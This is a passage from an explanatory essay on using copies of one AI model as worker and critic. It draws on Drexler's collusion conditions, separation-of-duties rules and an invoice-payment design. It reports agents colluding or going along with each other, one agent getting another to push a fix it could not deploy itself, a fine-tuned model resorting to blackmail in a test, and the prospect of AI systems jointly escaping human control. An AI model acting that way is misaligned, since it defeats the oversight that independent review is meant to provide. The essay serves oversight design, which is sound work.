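| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% |

The first two rows use one LoRA setting and the last two another, so only rows within each pair are directly comparable.

Giving the critic a different role prompt from the worker's might suppress a trait in the critic that still appears in the worker, which would make the critic more useful. But a developer who tests the model only under the critic's prompt could miss the trait.

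Subliminal learning can happen in a pipeline when a developer trains one role on another's output, for example by fine-tuning a critic on the worker's answers. If both started from the same base model, the critic could acquire a trait that nobody can see in the data. Agents do not learn this way by reading each other's messages, because reading does not change their weights. In a same-model pipeline with no such training, every role already has the trait.

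### Traits inherited from a different model

A new model can also inherit traits from a teacher model with different starting weights. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts several times, changing only which model wrote the answers.

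The model that resulted from using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had two of Gemini's quirks. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. These quirks largely disappeared when the answers came from other developers' models. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told that it was wrong, did not depend much on the source of the answers.

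About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when the researchers replaced the answers to the 5% of prompts that involved role-play, or deleted those prompts. They think similar behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones.

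The researchers treat these results as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because the teacher and the student had different starting weights. They have not established the actual cause. Still, the results suggest that a builder who uses two models from one company may not get a worker and a critic with different dispositions, particularly if the company trained one model on the other's answers.

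### Drexler's conditions for mutual checking

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems becomes harder as their number grows and as their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more varied. He was disputing the claim, made by some researchers, that very capable systems could not be trusted to check each other because they would cooperate to deceive people. Builders often want varied systems anyway, since competing proposals and different critics improve the answers.

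Drexler listed conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. His later version, which he restates in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adds limited communication.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Same-model pipeline | Claudius and Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Many roles, but one set of weights | Two agents |
| One refusal is enough to stop the plan | Yes, if any critic can block the work | Yes, when Cash's approval was required |
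| Different histories and opposed aims | Same training, though prompts can set opposed tasks | Same model and a common sales target |
| Limited communication | The builder can arrange this | An open Slack channel |
| One-off decisions that others cannot observe | The builder can arrange this | Continuing discussions and reports |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Shared training, but the builder can withhold details of the task | The two discussed strategy together |

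A same-model pipeline therefore mainly lacks the variety that comes from using differently trained models. Without it, having many critics also gives less protection. Suppose a worker gains 1 point if a hidden flaw gets past every critic and loses 4 points if any critic reports it. The worker gains on average by hiding the flaw only if the chance of success is above 80%. If each of ten critics has a 90% chance of passing the flaw and they decide independently, all ten pass it only 35% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is still 90%, so the worker gains on average by hiding the flaw. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their prompts and random sampling differ.

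In Drexler's 2025 proposal, competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the chosen plans, and separate systems monitor the results and report to people. At the shop, by contrast, Cash both set the targets and approved exceptions to the rules.

### Whether copies have the means or a reason to coordinate

Copies of one model may still have little opportunity to collude if their tasks are narrow. For example, a critic that receives one program, gives a verdict and keeps no memory of it cannot agree on a plan with the worker or return a favour later, and it may gain nothing by approving bad work. The builder can arrange this without a second model by controlling what each copy sees and which messages it can send.

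Copies can still predict each other despite these limits. A worker that would overlook a certain flaw has good reason to expect a copy of itself to overlook it too, so the two could act together without exchanging a message. The worker would still have to recognise that its critic is a copy, and the critic might decide differently because of its prompt.

Critics of Drexler's argument expect sufficiently capable systems to cooperate whenever they would all benefit, even if their aims differ. Two systems with different goals might both benefit from escaping human control first and dividing the gains afterwards. On this view, using different models would not be enough to prevent collusion. Drexler argues that builders can create conditions in which collusion would be fragile, not that any group of different systems is safe. Both arguments concern systems far more capable than those at the shop,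 and neither rests on experiments with such systems.

The evidence from current agents is limited and mixed. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests, so a copy in a supervising role does not always go along with the agent it supervises. But the agent investigating an incident at Anthropic asked another Claude agent to push a fix that it could not deploy itself, though it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

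The shop's refunds did not require collusion either. Cash only had to find Claudius's requests as reasonable as Claudius did. Closing the Slack channel outside business hours would have ended the all-night conversations, but Cash would probably still have approved most of the refunds.

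## Rules on independent review, from aviation and banking to AI agents

Long before AI agents existed, businesses had a rule called separation of duties, under which no single party may both carry out and approve a consequential action. The shop followed this rule in form, since Claudius requested refunds and Cash approved them.

### One payment, two people

Suppose a clerk enters a payment of $4,800 to a furniture supplier. The money goes out only after a manager checks the payment against the order and the delivery note. The clerk can't approve payments, and the manager can't enter them.

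In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney described how companies use this rule and how computers could enforce it. They divided a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who can do all four can pay a company that does not exist for goods that never arrive. If a different person does each step, the fraud needs accomplices. A company can also choose at random who handles each transaction, so that a dishonest clerk cannot count on a friend to approve it.

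Computer security has had a similar principle, separation of privilege, since the 1970s. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and one mistake or betrayal is then not enough to open it. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes.

Both rules guard against dishonest or careless people. A dishonest clerk has to persuade the manager to go along, and a careless clerk's mistake gets through only if the manager makes it too. The protection comes from the manager's separate mind, but the rules mention only separate people because, until recently, requiring a second person was enough to guarantee a second mind.

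People can share mistakes too. If a clerk and a manager learned the same wrong tax rule on the same course, the manager will approve the clerk's error. Two copies of one model are a much more extreme case, like colleagues who attended all the same classes. Software that enforces separation of duties usually checks only that two different accounts took part, so two copies with separate accounts will pass. Choosing the approver at random doesn't help if every candidate has the same weights.

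### The backup on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two units that measured its position and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both had the same hardware and software.

Engineers had written that software for Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. This was safe on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The error shut down the backup unit, and the active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

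The second unit was there in case a component broke, which would rarely happen to both units on the same flight. But both units were certain to fail once the rocket reached a speed their software could not handle.

A backup with separately written software might have survived, but only if its programmers had not made the same assumption about the flight path. The official inquiry pointed to a more direct remedy, which was to test the unit on the ground with simulated data from Ariane 5's own flight path. This external check would have exposed the fault no matter how many copies of the software the rocket carried.

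### What engineers mean by an independent reviewer

The engineering association IEEE (2005) distinguishes three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, which covers checking software. Technical independence means the reviewers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the review's budget, so they cannot cut the review short when money runs out. *Why IV&V Matters*, which concerns government projects, adds that nobody involved in development may take part in the review. IEEE (2025) now lists the 2024 edition of the standard as active.

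Under the 2004 edition, reviewers may use the developers' compiler, or their simulation if a second one would cost too much, but they must first test the shared tool for errors that could mask errors in the software. A foundation model that both writes and checks a program is arguably such a shared tool.

IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. A foundation model's popularity is a weak reason to exempt it, because providers often replace their models and wide use doesn't expose mistakes that users fail to notice.

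In the same edition, IEEE warns that a company checking its own software may overlook errors because its reviewers share the assumptions that hid those errors from its developers. IEEE still allows internal review when the staff's knowledge of the system matters more than objectivity. For software whose failure could kill people, regulations and other standards generally require a reviewer independent in all three ways.

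IEEE also suggests comparing a program with a separately built prototype, because it expects that two independent sources will rarely make similar errors. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason to doubt this expectation.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software since 2011, requires a separate person for independent checks, but not a separate organisation. A check counts as independent if someone "other than the developer" performs it, and a tool may do the equivalent work. More objectives require independence when a failure would be more dangerous. At the strictest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require it, compared with 2 of 26 at the lowest level that has any objectives.

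If one copy of a model wrote aircraft software and another copy checked it, the second copy would presumably count as a tool. Unless somebody verified the second copy's output, the developer would have to qualify that copy, which means providing evidence that it works reliably. Giving it a different role name would not provide that evidence.

### What bank supervisors and the EU require

US bank supervisors dealt with a related problem in 2011. Banks use statistical models to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model may be reluctant to find fault with it. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, the two regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties". (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national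 banks.)

Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, understand the subject, and have enough authority to get the model changed. At Anthropic's shop, Cash had influence because it could refuse a refund. A model's closest equivalent to an incentive is what its training has disposed it to do, and Cash had the same dispositions from training as Claudius.

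The two regulators also recommended comparing a bank's model with an alternative one, but warned banks not to take false comfort from a close match. The same warning applies to treating agreement between two language models as proof. The regulators were also cautious about relying on a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge and still calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but the test of a review is its rigour rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation. It also tells banks to consider the risk from several models together, including their reliance on common assumptions, data or methods, a description that fits a same-model pipeline well.

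However, the Federal Reserve left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. Banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. The guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the regulators' plans to request information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

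Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, nobody may act on the match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

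Two copies of a model clearly cannot satisfy that rule. Requiring two people does not guarantee independent judgments either, because both may defer to the system if they see the same blurred image next to a high confidence score.

| Rule | What must be separate | Could a second copy of the model be the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012, 2004 edition | Understanding, tools, management and budget | At most as a shared tool that the reviewers have tested |
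| DO-178C | The developer and the person checking | As a tool, with evidence that it works |
| US bank guidance | The model's builders and the experts who challenge it | The guidance expects people and does not cover generative AI |
| EU AI Act, biometric matches | Two people's confirmations | No |

### Guidance for agents and Nadella's proposal

Official guidance for AI agents is newer. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a governance framework that combines limits on what agents can access with human approval at important points. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025, including cascading failure, in which an error spreads from one agent to others. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on securing agents.

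Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has explicitly called for using more than one model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat an AI model as they would a powerful employee. A model can do harm without being malicious, because anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit this damage with measures such as checking identities, restricting access and recording activity.

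Nadella's first design principle is that no important outcome should depend on a single model, and that no model should "be responsible for verifying its own work". Read literally, this rules out a pipeline in which one model fills every role and the critic has the final say, because a new prompt does not make the critic a different model.

But Nadella does not think a second model is enough. He writes that companies should use models to test one another, but that this can leave one opaque model monitoring another inside opaque software. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be kept outside the model. He also wants records that people can read and no model can alter, tests that include failures and attacks, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

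The essay gives no measurements of how much model diversity helps. Microsoft sells software for managing agents and access to models from several companies, so it would profit if customers followed the advice. But most of the controls would work just as well with one model, and they are close to what companies already require of their employees.

### One pipeline that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses one foundation model for every role in paying its invoices. A reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account from each invoice. A worker matches these details with the order and the delivery record, and drafts a payment. A critic approves or rejects the draft, and ordinary payment software sends the approved payments.

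The company can separate a lot without adding a second model:

| What to separate | How | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The worker can draft payments but not approve them, and the critic can approve them but not edit them | One role completing a payment alone |
| Information | The critic gets the order and delivery record from the company's database, not from the worker | The worker's errors reaching the critic as facts |
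| Context | The critic starts a new conversation, without the worker's reasoning | A persuasive but wrong argument swaying the critic |
| Logs | The payment software records every action in a file that no role can change | A role giving a false account of what it did |
| Power to stop | A person can halt the pipeline, and code blocks payments above a limit | One mistake repeating hundreds of times |

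Three invoices show how much these measures protect against. The first comes with a note saying the supplier has changed banks. A fraudster wrote the note and owns the new account. The reader extracts the new account number as usual, but the payment software rejects the payment because it takes account numbers only from a list that an employee updates after phoning the supplier. As in CaMeL, the protection doesn't depend on any model recognising the fraud.

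The second is a $4,800 bill that the company has already paid, now with a slightly different invoice number. The worker and the critic both mistake it for a new bill. But the order was for $4,800, so nothing is still owed on it, and a simple comparison in code stops the payment.

The third is from a consultant who charges $150 an hour and bills 40 hours, including 10 for travel. The contract sets half the usual rate for travel, so the company owes 30 × $150 + 10 × $75 = $5,250. The model misreads the lower rate as applying only to travel abroad, so the worker drafts a payment of $6,000. The critic reads the contract in a new conversation, makes the same mistake and approves the payment.

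All five measures worked as intended on the third invoice, and the company still overpaid by $750. The critic had its own permissions and copy of the contract. The log accurately records two identical mistakes. The payment was below the limit, and nobody had a reason to stop it.

The company cannot separate what the model learned in training between roles. This includes its knowledge, such as how it interprets a contract clause, its biases, such as self-preference, and any trained aims or general tendencies, such as the eagerness to please that Anthropic suspects in Claudius and Cash.

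The company can reduce the effects of these shared weaknesses by adding a note to the critic's prompt that explains the travel clause, or by telling the critic to ignore appeals for sympathy. But somebody has to know about a weakness before writing an instruction against it. Limits on permissions reduce the damage even from weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

Those limits must also cover messages between roles, since one agent can ask another to do what it is not allowed to do itself, as happened at Anthropic. If the worker can write to the critic, it can press for approval, so a safer design gives the critic a form with fixed fields and no space to argue for approval.

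The power to stop a pipeline also requires planning. A person who halts it halfway through a batch of 200 payments needs to know which ones have already gone out, and the company may not be able to recover those. If the payment software holds each batch for an hour before sending it, stopping the pipeline during that hour can still prevent the loss.

### The cost of requiring a second model

A different model in the critic's role might read the travel clause correctly. The objection to requiring one is that the company would have to test and pay for another model, which may also be a worse reviewer.

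Suppose the worker drafts 10,000 payments a year and gets 100 of them wrong. A critic on the same model shares the flaws behind 50 of those errors and approves all 50. It also misses 10% of the other 50, so 55 wrong payments go out. A weaker model from another vendor shares the flaws behind only 20 of the errors, but it misses 30% of the other 80. It lets through 20 + 24 = 44 wrong payments, so the company is better off. If it missed half of those 80, however, 60 wrong payments would go out, and the company would be better off with the original critic.

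A weaker critic may also delay more correct payments. In the next table, the original critic wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,900 correct drafts and the second model rejects 5%. An employee spends ten minutes on each wrongly rejected draft. The last row is based on the assumption that the two critics' remaining mistakes are independent.

| Who must approve | Wrong payments sent | Correct payments held up | Staff time |
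|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on the same model | 55 | 198 | 33 hours |
| Critic on a weaker second model | 44 | 495 | 83 hours |
| Both critics | About 31 | About 683 | 114 hours |

Replacing the critic prevents 11 wrong payments and takes about 50 hours of staff time. If the average error costs the company $200, the change saves $2,200, which may not cover the wages, but at $20,000 per error it saves $220,000.

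The case for a second model is therefore stronger when more is at stake, and existing rules mostly work this way. IEEE and DO-178C require more independence where failures are more dangerous, the Federal Reserve expects closer scrutiny of models that matter more to a bank, and Anthropic requires more human approvals for riskier code. A company could reasonably use one model for small routine invoices and require a second model or a person for large ones.

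The objection is stronger when one model is clearly the best, as in Barrak's pipelines, than when several are about equally good, as in Chen's comparison. But neither study tested payment reviewers, so a company would need to try the candidate models on its own invoices.

A rule that required only a different vendor could also be easy to satisfy without any benefit, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models with different brand names can make nearly identical errors. A better rule would require evidence, as IEEE does for shared tools. The company could plant known errors in a few hundred draft payments, give them to both critics, and count the errors each misses and the errors both miss, instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

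Nadella also asks for validation that is "independent of the intelligence being validated", which need not involve another model. For the consultant's invoices, an employee could read the contract once and turn the travel clause into a formula. The payment software would then calculate $5,250 from the hours on the invoice and hold any draft for a different amount. This would take less effort than testing a second vendor's model. However, it would work only for contracts whose terms can be written as a formula, and a mistake by the employee would affect every later invoice.
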